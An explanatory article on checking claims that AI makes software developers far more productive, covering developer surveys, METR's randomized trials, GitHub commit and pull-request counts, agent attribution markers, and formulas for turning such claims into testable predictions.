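# Using public data to test claims that AI raises productivity

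## Why people look to public data to check claims about AI and productivity

Since about 2025, many software developers and their employers have said that AI makes them two, five or ten times as productive. One way to check is to look at public indicators, which are data series that anyone can access, that come from ordinary activity, and that were not produced to measure AI's effect. Examples include published code, new apps in the app stores, job advertisements, national productivity statistics, patents and scientific papers. Software gets most of the attention because programmers adopted AI tools early and do much of their work on open websites. Strictly, a productivity gain means more output of the same quality from the same human effort, but people often use the term more loosely, which causes much of the difficulty in checking these claims.

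### What people have claimed

In late December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote of having "a sense that I could be 10X more powerful" by combining the new tools properly. The line resonated with other programmers, including Manrubia (2025) in *Back to the starting line*. Karpathy was describing potential, without naming a task or a measured gain, and he attributed the missing boost to his own lack of skill.

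The same week, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that in thirty days he had completed 259 pull requests containing 497 commits, and that AI had written every line (quoted in Willison, 2025). His count covers one month of one unusual person's work, with no comparable month without AI.

Anthropic reported in its stock-market prospectus that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The share was over 80% in May and in the low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This share measures who typed the code, so it can rise without any gain in productivity. If an engineer gets Claude to write exactly the program they would have written by hand, in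 the same time, the share goes from 0 to 100% but the engineer produces nothing extra. Anthropic also reported in the prospectus that the daily volume of code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 average, though it had called an earlier eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, according to Fortune (2026).

### Some software terms

Checking these claims from outside a company requires a few terms. A repository holds a software project's code files and a record of every change to them. GitHub, a website that Microsoft owns, hosts a very large share of the world's repositories. Companies keep most of theirs private, while open-source projects let anyone read the code and usually let anyone propose changes. A commit is one saved change, and it counts as one whether it fixes a spelling mistake or rewrites half the program. A pull request is a request to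 merge a set of changes into a project. Normally another contributor reads and tests the changes, asks for corrections and then merges them, though some projects merge without review.

A release is a version of a piece of software that developers publish for users. Developers publish many releases through a package registry, a public catalogue of components that other programmers can download and use in their own software. Two of the largest are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python.

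A coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. Earlier assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while a person typed. A person can now run several agents at once while doing something else, which makes it harder to tell how long any one task took.

### What users report

Evidence on productivity gains comes from users' own reports, controlled experiments and public indicators. Asking users is the cheapest method. METR (2026), a nonprofit research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more valuable the work they now deliver is).

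The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected the gain in value to be smaller. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. Without AI the researcher would never have built it, so counting the whole week as time saved overstates the gain. Simon Willison, a programmer and an enthusiast for AI tools, made a related point in *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive* (2025). He estimated a gain of two to five times on typing code, but added that typing code is a small part of the job.

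Surveys can reach people inside companies that don't share their code with outsiders, and can cover things that logs don't record. But respondents have to estimate how a month would have gone without AI, which nobody observed. METR's sample was also lopsided, since only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about its earlier results on overconfidence, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but says they may have overcorrected.

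### Controlled experiments

In a controlled experiment, the researcher decides at random who may use AI, or on which tasks, so the difference in productivity can't be due to keener or more talented people choosing to use it. Early experiments mostly found that AI raised productivity. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, finished a JavaScript exercise 55.8% faster than a control group. The other, a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, found an average gain of 26%, with little or none for senior developers who knew their code well.

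Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, objected to both designs. The JavaScript exercise was a very basic web server, unlike most real work and probably close to examples in the AI's training data. The field trials used real work but counted outputs such as commits and pull requests, which AI can increase by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. For their own trial at METR, they recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. These were mature projects, averaging more than a million lines of code.

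Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their working time, while screen recordings allowed checks. Since they had fixed the list before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result by changing what counted as a task. The quantity of interest was

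S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so that −50% means half the time and +100% means twice the time. A tenfold speedup would be −90%.

The developers took 19% longer when they used AI, after adjusting for how hard they had expected each task to be, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after doing the work they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who saw the study design predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers' forecasts of which tasks would take long correlated fairly well with the actual times, but they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect and off by about 40 percentage points.

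The recordings suggest that with AI the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and reading the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI-allowed tasks also produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so anyone measuring productivity by lines of code could easily have reported a gain.

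Sixteen people is a small sample, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to new or unfamiliar projects, where AI might well help. The models are also long out of date, so the 19% figure is no use as a measure of how AI affects programmers now. The participants' mistake in judging their own speed is harder to dismiss, though it too rests on those 16 people. METR knew of no other study that had collected both survey responses and experimental timings from the same group.

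METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, the estimate moved to −18%, a speedup, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the new developers, it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero, and METR does not trust the central figures because developers had stopped wanting to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

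The missing people and tasks are mostly the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger than its estimate, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says more firmly that newer models cause "material acceleration". TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speedup overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer with the largest estimated gain, all far below tenfold. But a reanalysis cannot recover the tasks nobody submitted, so it is weak evidence against large gains among the heaviest users.

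This problem gets worse as the tools get better. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, avoided it by giving everyone AI. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that gives an existing AI model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But the pilot covers only one task, and it doesn't measure how much either model adds over working by hand.

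### Public indicators

Researchers can use public indicators without recruiting volunteers, because the records exist whether or not anyone is studying AI. The records cover millions of people, and many go back years before the first coding agents, so researchers can use the earlier data to estimate a baseline, which is what the series would have done without AI. Anyone who doubts an analysis can download the data and repeat it.

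In METR's survey, seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public output from the work that two of them had done with AI. In both cases it was confident that the respondent had overstated the gain, or at least that the enormously more valuable work was not visible from outside. The second possibility matters because plenty of valuable work never becomes public. FlowingData's *Lack of promised coding productivity with AI tools* reports that the developer Mike Judge timed his own work and found no statistically significant effect from AI. Judge then asked why there was no flood of cheap new software if AI had made everyone so productive.

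Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers in the 1980s. In 1987, after businesses had spent heavily on computers for years, the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and many economists attributed much of the increase to computers. It would have been wrong in 1987 to conclude that computers were useless, or to take their widespread use as proof that output per worker had already risen.

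A public series that stays flat can mean that AI has done little, that its effect is too small or too local to show up in the data, or that the effect hasn't happened yet. A rising series is also hard to interpret, because AI use outside experiments isn't randomly assigned and early adopters tend to differ from other people. In February 2026, METR cited a figure that Claude Code writes about 4% of GitHub commits as an example of the statistics already available. That is good evidence of use, but it doesn't measure how many of those commits people would have made anyway or whether the changes were any good.

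Some analysts use records of work to estimate how many hours it would have taken. Epoch AI, a research group, did this with the public repository where OpenAI develops Codex. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. By their estimates, the output on a small but growing fraction of contributors' working days would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. Epoch AI took the method from METR, where a researcher (2026) had used an automated judge on logs of people working with coding agents and estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. The judge's estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, and the researcher treated the figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The logs were private, so outsiders could not have repeated the calculation.

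## Turning a claim into a prediction that data could contradict

The claim that AI makes developers ten times as productive is hard to check because it doesn't specify which public indicator should rise, how far or when. To make it testable, someone has to specify who gains, at which stage of their work, by what factor, by when, and in which series the gain should appear. One such prediction is that by the end of 2027, developers who use coding agents will publish ten times as many new iPhone apps as they would have without agents, and that the gain will appear in the monthly count of new apps in Apple's App Store. An outsider could check this prediction, which may well be false. Ideally the person making the claim fills in these details, since a sceptic might pick a version that is easy to refute.

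The stage being measured matters because a large gain in commits can shrink a lot before it reaches releases, so a claim of ten times the commits does not imply ten times the software.

### What the factor measures

People use "ten times as productive" to mean several different things. In a note on how people change their tasks once they have AI, METR (2026) separates the gain on old tasks (how much faster someone can do the work they did before AI), the gain on new tasks (how much faster they can do the work they now choose) and the gain in value.

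In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and spends an hour on each document and each pull request, producing four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value falls between the two, if the engineer divides the day sensibly. Someone outside the company who counted only pull requests would see a 100% increase.

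The gap widens as AI gets faster. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on old tasks and 200% on new ones, and the gain in value is 124% under METR's assumptions. These rankings also hold only if people know how much AI helps them, and the developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues did not.

Public indicators mostly record new tasks, because they record what people chose to do once they had AI. Some of these are what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them much less work, such as a dashboard that a researcher would never have built by hand. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the example of daily literature reviews that take five minutes with ChatGPT and would take eight hours without it.

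### From a group's gain to a total

Most public totals mix the output of people who use AI with that of people who don't. Let s be the adoption share, meaning the part of baseline output produced by those who now use the tool, and let g be their output multiplier, meaning their output with AI divided by their output before. If baseline output is 1, the people without AI still produce 1 − s and the adopters now produce s × g. The total therefore grows by the factor

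G = (1 − s) + sg = 1 + s(g − 1).

If AI makes the developers behind 5% of output ten times as productive, G = 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.45. If it makes the developers behind 45% of output twice as productive, G = 1 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45 as well. The total is the same in both cases, but adopters produce a different share of it (sg/G), 34% in the tenfold case and 62% in the twofold case. Counts per developer or attribution markers (traces such as a co-author line that show an AI tool took part) could therefore distinguish the two cases.

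It is easy to put the wrong share into the formula. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that by early 2026 Claude Code had signed or authored more than 5% of commits to public repositories on GitHub. Someone might set s to 0.05 and g to 10 and expect 45% more commits. But 5% is a share of current commits, and s is a share of baseline output. If a is the adopters' share of current output, the formula becomes

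G = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/g),

which gives 1.05 here. People who make 5% of commits after a tenfold gain made only about 0.5% of them before, so a total that barely moved would be no evidence against their claim. The 5% is also almost certainly too low, according to Demirer and colleagues, because many developers commit AI's work under their own names.

A high share of AI-written code can also go with a small productivity gain. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to identify AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the US, but the estimated increase in quarterly output was 3.6%.

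The dilution formula also assumes that AI leaves everyone else's output unchanged. If experienced developers spend more time reviewing adopters' pull requests, total output will grow by less than the formula predicts. If people who had never written software start publishing it with AI, the total will grow by more, even if no existing developer becomes faster.

### The limit set by work that AI doesn't speed up

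A similar calculation applies within one person's job. Suppose coding takes a share c of the working time and AI makes it k times faster. The coding then takes c/k, and the rest still takes 1 − c, so

speedup = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/k).

If coding is 30% of the job and becomes 10 times faster, the whole job takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so it is 1.37 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the job would still be only 1/0.7 = 1.43 times faster. To make a whole job ten times faster, AI has to do 90% of it instantly or speed up more than 90% of it.

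Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about the limits of adding processors to a computer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents, treating the parts of a task that need new human thinking as the work that doesn't get faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on computer hardware design, gives an example in which writing the design takes 20% of the project's time and becomes 20 times faster. The whole project then goes 1.235 times faster, and would go only 1.25 times faster even if writing the design took no time.

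Neither example rules out large gains from AI. The 20% is an assumption, and agents can also help with specifying, debugging and checking a design, which would raise c. Anyone who claims a tenfold gain for developers should therefore be able to say how developers spend their week and which parts of that work AI speeds up. The formula also holds the mix of work fixed, but people may choose to do more coding once it takes less time.

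### How well one kind of work replaces another

How much that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives two examples. Extra left shoes are useless without right ones, so their elasticity is zero. Margarine can replace butter almost completely, so their elasticity is very high. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below one, in which case the scarcer input limits output, and substitutes when it is above one.

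Economists often put this into a constant-elasticity production function, which is a formula for output in terms of inputs:

Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here C is the amount of coding a person gets done, N is the amount of everything else (design, testing, talking to users), α sets the weight on coding, and σ is the elasticity. Y, the value of the result, is a kind of average of C and N. The lower σ is, the closer this average is to the smaller of the two. "Constant elasticity" means that σ stays the same however much coding there is.

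Suppose someone spends a share c of their time on coding, becomes k times faster at it, and then divides their time again to get the most output. Cunningham derives their gain as

[(1 − c) + c × k^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1)).

With σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. The table applies it to the developer who spends 30% of the time coding and becomes ten times faster at it, and to Cunningham's case of a fivefold speedup on 10% of the time.

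| Elasticity σ | 5× faster on 10% of the time | 10× faster on 30% of the time | Share of time then spent coding (30% case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09× | 1.37× | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.12× | 1.58× | 12% |
| 1 | 1.17× | 2.00× | 30% |
| 2 | 1.40× | 3.70× | 81% |
| Perfect substitutes | 5× | 10× | 100% |

So a tenfold speedup at coding could make the developer anywhere from 1.37 to 10 times as productive, depending on σ. The last column helps narrow this range, because σ can be worked out from how people divided their time before and after AI. If coding and other tasks are complements, people spend less time on coding once it is fast, because something else has become the bottleneck. Cunningham warns that σ may not stay constant for very large speedups.

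Demirer and colleagues provide some evidence on the size of σ in software. They treat software production as a chain of stages, and estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. By their estimates, if people put in no extra effort at the next stage, unlimited output at one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most about 59%. They call their model highly stylised, and fitted it to data on early autocomplete tools, which only help people write code, whereas agents can also take over some of the later stages.

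Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up tasks that are substitutes for other work. This is compatible with a low elasticity of substitution between stages, because a program has to be tested before release, while a researcher can do a literature review instead of an interview.

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will not speed up until AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", the slow steps on which everything else depends. METR's note discusses Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that the chatbot Claude could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They estimated that people regularly use Claude for 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it makes those tasks five times faster. With an elasticity of one, the gain is roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or 17%. METR thinks this is probably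 too high because people give Claude the requests it handles well, and the rest of the work in the same category may not speed up as much.

### When a flat series counts against a claim

A flat data series is evidence against a claimed productivity gain only if the gain would have shown up in that series.

A productivity gain raises output only if people want more of it. A team that maintains a finished program may use AI to do the same work with fewer people. Its releases then stay flat, and the gain appears in its payroll. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks it highly unlikely that output across the economy would stay fixed after a surge in productivity, since lower costs lead to lower prices and more sales. But a single data series can stay flat because nobody needs more of that product.

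A gain is detectable in a data series only if adoption is wide enough. If the smallest detectable change is 10%, then by the dilution formula a twofold gain would show up once it reached the people who produce 10% of baseline output. A tenfold gain would have to reach the producers of just over 1%, and a 1.2-fold gain the producers of half, so claims of very large gains are the easiest to refute.

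The output has to be public. Using internal GitHub data from November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that they could identify 24.2% of users of autonomous coding agents from public repositories.

Enough time has to pass before productivity data can contradict a claim about AI. Syverson describes a "productivity J-curve" for technologies that businesses use in many different ways, such as electricity and computers. To benefit from AI, a company has to train its staff and redesign how it works. Official statistics count the money it spends on this as a cost but don't count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later the company uses that know-how to produce more, and measured productivity is too high. Syverson and two colleagues found that, for some earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade.

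The J-curve is a reasonable argument for patience, but people could also use it to excuse any flat series indefinitely. In a note to clients quoted by Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote, "Maybe there is a J-curve effect for AI [...] Maybe not." Anyone who relies on the J-curve should say in advance when they expect it to end.

The date also affects how large an effect to expect in the data. A 17% gain spread over five years would add about 3.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would be very hard to miss. Over twenty years, it would add about 0.8 points a year.

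Finally, the effect has to be larger than the series' normal noise. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates whether American productivity is in a period of slow growth (about 1.3% a year) or fast growth (about 3%). The model took up to two years to detect the changes of 1997 and 2005, and has given false alarms, mostly around recessions. In late 2024, a revision to the official figures raised average growth since 2019 by 0.21 points a year, and the model's probability of fast growth rose to 41%. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that later quarters of growth change economists' view of the trend even more than revisions to old data do, so even perfectly accurate figures for this year would not be enough to determine the current trend.

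### Why a rising series proves less than it seems to

A predicted rise in a series is weak evidence for a claim if other causes would probably have pushed the series up anyway. Suppose a series has a 90% chance of rising if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance beforehand should raise that only to 60% after seeing the rise. If the series had just a 10% chance of rising when the claim is false, they should raise it to 90%.

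Several things could explain why American productivity growth rose from an average of about 1.5% a year in the 2010s to about 2.2% since mid-2022. Syverson notes that the acceleration began while investment in AI was still small, and that its start matches a rise in business formation and job-switching during the pandemic, though AI may be contributing by now. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the pattern across industries looks more like companies shedding workers they had kept on through 2020 and 2021.

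Kwa points out that the amount of code can also rise because AI writes more lines to do the same job or because people use it to write barely useful programs.

A bet can be precise enough to settle without showing whether AI caused the result. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* gives the terms of a bet between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson bet that US productivity growth in private businesses outside farming would average over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. On the prediction site Metaculus, 14 forecasters put his chance of winning at 66%. The bet will have a clear winner because it specifies a data series, a threshold and a date. But the period includes the pandemic and almost three years before ChatGPT came out, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI had done very little.

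### Writing the prediction down first

Choosing the threshold before seeing the data is important, because someone who has already seen the data can always find a threshold that it passes or fails. The table gives the details for a claim about developers and one about the American economy. The numbers are illustrative, and someone who believes either claim might choose different ones.

| | Developers | Whole economy |
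|---|---|---|
| Claim | Coding agents make app developers ten times as productive | AI is doing for American productivity what computers did around 2000 |
| Who gains | Publishers of iPhone apps who use agents | US businesses outside farming |
| Stage of work | New apps published | Output per hour worked |
| Series | New apps per month in Apple's App Store | Official figures for labour productivity |
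| Expected without the gain | 30,000–50,000 a month | Growth of 2.2% a year |
| Size of the gain | g = 10, s = 50%, so G = 5.5 | Growth rises to 3% a year |
| Counts against the claim | Fewer than 165,000 a month | 2.4% a year or less |
| Fits the claim | 165,000 a month or more | 2.8% a year or more |
| Period | October to December 2027 | End of 2026 to end of 2029, read in late 2030 |
| Reasons to set the test aside | Far fewer publishers use agents than assumed, or Apple changes which apps it accepts | A recession in 2028 or 2029 |

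Demirer and colleagues measured 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, which serves here as a rough baseline. The threshold of 165,000 is 5.5 times the bottom of that range, which makes the test easier for the claim to pass. If agents had reached the publishers behind only 20% of baseline output, G would be 2.8 and the threshold would fall to 84,000. The monthly count had already reached about 100,000 by April 2026, so this series could no longer contradict that version of the claim. Newcomers also add to the count, so a total above 165,000 would not show that established developers had become ten times as productive. Testing that would require a count of new apps from publishers who were already active in 2024.

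In the economic example, 3% is roughly the growth rate of the 1995–2004 boom, and 2.2% is the rate since mid-2022. A result within 0.2 points of the 2.6% midpoint would be inconclusive, because the 2024 revision was about that large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports 2.1% growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so growth would still have to speed up considerably for the claim to pass. A believer who thinks that AI's J-curve will last into the 2030s would need to set a later date now.

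## Commits, pull requests and repositories

People who check claims about developers usually start with GitHub's numbers. The site received 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as in September 2025, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). But some of the best-known growth figures come from dividing one kind of count by another, and outsiders can see only a small part of the activity on the site.

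### Where the counts come from

The largest totals come from *Octoverse*, a report that GitHub publishes each autumn using internal records that nobody else can check. *Octoverse* (2025) covers September 2024 to August 2025 and, except where noted, only public activity, excluding bots where GitHub could identify them. *Octoverse* (2026) covers October 2025 to September 2026, and its totals generally include private repositories too, according to EconoTimes.

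Outsiders can use GitHub's search interface to count pull requests, such as the public ones from a given week that contain a certain phrase. They can search only the repositories they have permission to read. According to GitHub's documentation, a search covers at most 4,000 matching repositories, and a search that runs too long returns the results found so far, flagged as possibly incomplete.

Researchers who want a longer history use GitHub's events feed, a running list of public activity such as pushes, pull requests and comments. A project called GH Archive has saved copies of the feed since 2011, but the copies are incomplete. GitHub shows only the latest 300 events at a time, over three pages, and a contributor pointed out on the project's issue page in May 2024 that GH Archive was reading only the first page. If it still does, it will miss a larger share of events as traffic grows,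 and so understate the growth.

The biggest omission is private repositories, which outsiders can't see by any of these routes. GitHub reported that 81.5% of contributions in 2025, which include pushes, issues, pull requests, reviews and comments, happened in private repositories. The number of private repositories also grew faster, by 33% against 19% for public ones, so public activity may not follow the same trend as total activity.

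### Breaks in the data

Until October 2025, the events feed gave the number of commits in each push (an upload of one or more commits to GitHub) and summarised those commits. On 7 October GitHub removed these details, along with some fields from pull request records, to make the feed faster. GitHub (2025) had announced the change in August and noted that anyone could still fetch the missing details through its main interface. But that takes extra requests, and GitHub limits how many each user can make. A count of commits taken from the feed alone therefore stops on 7 October, while a count of pushes continues as before.

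Harness, which sells software that measures engineering teams, relied on the feed. Its *GitHub Commit Ingestion Breaking Change* reports that from 7 October 2025 to 5 January 2026 the company failed to record any commit that wasn't part of a pull request. These were only about 3.17% of its customers' commits, and it later recovered most of them. The share lost would be larger for hobbyists, who often push commits without a pull request.

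GitHub dates the sharp acceleration in agent use to the second half of December 2025, so a comparison of commits before and after that date has to cross the break. Gaps have also been harder to repair since January 2025, when GitHub cut the feed's history from 90 days to 30 (*Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API*, 2024). A researcher whose collection program fails now has only a month to notice.

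Counts from GitHub search can miss pull requests or repositories when the search index is incomplete. On 28 April 2026, a GitHub repair job meant for a single repository deleted 1.79 billion pull requests from the index, about 49% of the total. The pull requests themselves were safe, and GitHub finished rebuilding the index on 1 May, according to its *Incomplete pull request results in repositories* (2026). Pull request counts made by search in between could have been far too low. A smaller fault in September 2025 left up to 1.5% of repositories out of search results.

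### How many commits?

Published counts of GitHub commits around 2025 include nearly 1 billion, 5 billion and 12.9 billion. The 5 billion figure comes from *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, which counts only public projects and leaves out automated activity. The 12.9 billion figure is GitHub's own count for the year before the 2026 Octoverse period, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

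The smallest figure is from the 2025 Octoverse, where GitHub reported that developers "pushed nearly 1 billion commits", up 25%. This is almost certainly a count of pushes, because the same report gives an average of 82.19 million pushes a month, or 986 million a year, which is also the number it gives for commits. GitHub's follow-up post, *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*, uses the number for pushes in its title and for commits in its text.

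This confusion led to the claim that commits on GitHub had risen 14-fold in a year. In April 2026 GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that there had been 1 billion commits in 2025 and that there were now 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion in the year. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026), among others, repeated the comparison. If there were already 12.9 billion commits in the year to September 2025, the average was about 248 million a week, and 275 million would be a rise of only 11%.

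The true rise by April was probably larger than 11%, because GitHub also seems to have changed how it counts commits. In the spring, GitHub (2026) published a chart in which monthly commits peaked at 1.4 billion, while the figures in EconoTimes imply up to 1.48 billion in September 2025. If both counted commits the same way, commits would hardly have grown over a winter in which GitHub was struggling to keep up with demand. Fourteenfold is still far too high, since even in September 2026, after a summer of much faster growth, monthly commits were only about six times their level a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.

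The table sets the two Octoverse reports side by side.

| Measure | Octoverse 2025 (year to August 2025) | Octoverse 2026 (year to September 2026) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 986 million | 17.9 billion | Not comparable |
| Commits | No separate count | 34.3 billion | 2.7× on GitHub's count of 12.9 billion for the year before |
| Merged pull requests | 518.7 million (43.2 million a month) | 1.3 billion (3.5 million a day) | 2.5×, if the definitions match |
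| Contributions to public repositories | 1.12 billion | 2.5 billion | 2.2× |

The two figures for pushes use different definitions, so the eighteenfold rise they imply is wrong. For the 2026 report, GitHub recalculated earlier years with matching definitions and found that the new figure of 17.9 billion exceeded the 2024 and 2025 totals combined. If pushes grew 25% from 2024 to 2025, as reported in 2025, the 2025 total was at most about 9.9 billion, and pushes have since grown at least 1.8-fold.

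The 2.5× growth in merged pull requests is also uncertain. In one place in the 2025 report, GitHub described the 518.7 million as merges in public repositories. If that is right, 2.5× is too high, because the 2026 total includes private ones. But the pushes and new pull requests in the 2025 report add up to about 1.56 billion, more than the 1.12 billion contributions of every kind that GitHub counted in public repositories. Some of those totals therefore probably include private work, but the report doesn't make clear which. Contributions to public repositories are the safest comparison, though GitHub shifted the twelve-month window by a month.

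With those caveats, merged pull requests kept pace with pushes and commits over the year as a whole but lagged towards the end. In GitHub's most recent monthly comparison, there were six times as many commits as a year earlier but four times as many merged pull requests, so there were about 50% more commits per merge. Agents may be saving their work more often, or more of the work may never get merged, but the totals don't show which.

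### How agents leave marks

To find out how much of this activity involves AI, researchers look for attribution markers. When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and commit the change, the agent edits the files and saves a commit, which stores the author's name and email address and a message describing the change. The agent writes the message and, unless the developer has turned this off, adds a line that begins "Co-authored-by:" and names Claude. The developer is still listed as the author, though some agents, such as GitHub's Copilot agent, can be listed as the author instead.

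The agent may then upload the commit on a branch, a separate line of work within the project. Codex starts its branch names with a standard prefix, which is a second kind of marker. If the agent opens a pull request from its own account, the account name is a third. Many projects also keep instruction files for agents, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which show that somebody set up an agent there. Researchers can count agents by searching for these lines, prefixes, accounts and files. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used search rules for more than 50 agents.

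Each kind of marker is easy to lose. Users can commit an agent's work under their own names, switch off the co-author line in Claude Code's settings, or change the prefix in Codex's. Autocomplete tools leave no marker. The counts are therefore a minimum for how many commits AI touched, but not for how much code it wrote, because a commit gets the same marker whether the agent wrote all of it or one line.

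Most people never change a default setting, so the vendor's choice of default has a large effect on an agent's measured share of commits. Suppose two agents each write 6% of public commits. The first adds its marker unless users object, which 10% do, while the second adds it only on request, which 5% make. A tracker that counts markers would put the first at 5.4% and the second at 0.3%. If the second vendor then switched its default, its measured share could jump to 5.4% within weeks without any increase in use. Researchers should check the vendor's release notes before interpreting a sudden rise as adoption.

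Trackers also change their methods. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which follows pull requests in public repositories, can count those from Copilot, Jules and Devin exactly, because these agents use their own accounts or workflows. Its figures for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex are estimates, and since November 2025 it has used a different signal to identify Codex pull requests.

### What the markers show

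In the week of 29 September 2025, Claude Code's marker appeared on about 180,000 of 27.7 million public commits, or 0.7%. By the week of 16 March 2026 it appeared on 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5%, according to Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the developer Paul Kinlan. All AI coding tools together came to roughly 5%.

Total public commits more than doubled over those months, and commits marked as Claude Code's accounted for only about 8% of the increase. Some of the rest were surely AI's work under a developer's name, and some probably came from automated jobs or people new to GitHub, but the counts don't show the proportions.

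Robbes and colleagues measured adoption by project instead of by commit. They examined 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted a coding agent by 21 February 2026. When they updated the study at the end of May, the range was 31.63% to 38.23%. Newer projects were more likely to use agents, but large, mature projects had adopted them about as often as small ones, and established organisations were among the users.

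These shares are much higher than 5% mainly because a project can count as an adopter on the basis of a single instruction file or marked commit, even if people write everything else by hand. If every project on GitHub tried an agent once, adoption by this measure would be 100%, but the share of marked commits would be close to zero.

Pull requests give the highest figures. GitHub reported that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number. According to Rojas, GitHub treats the share as a minimum because it counts only agents it can detect.

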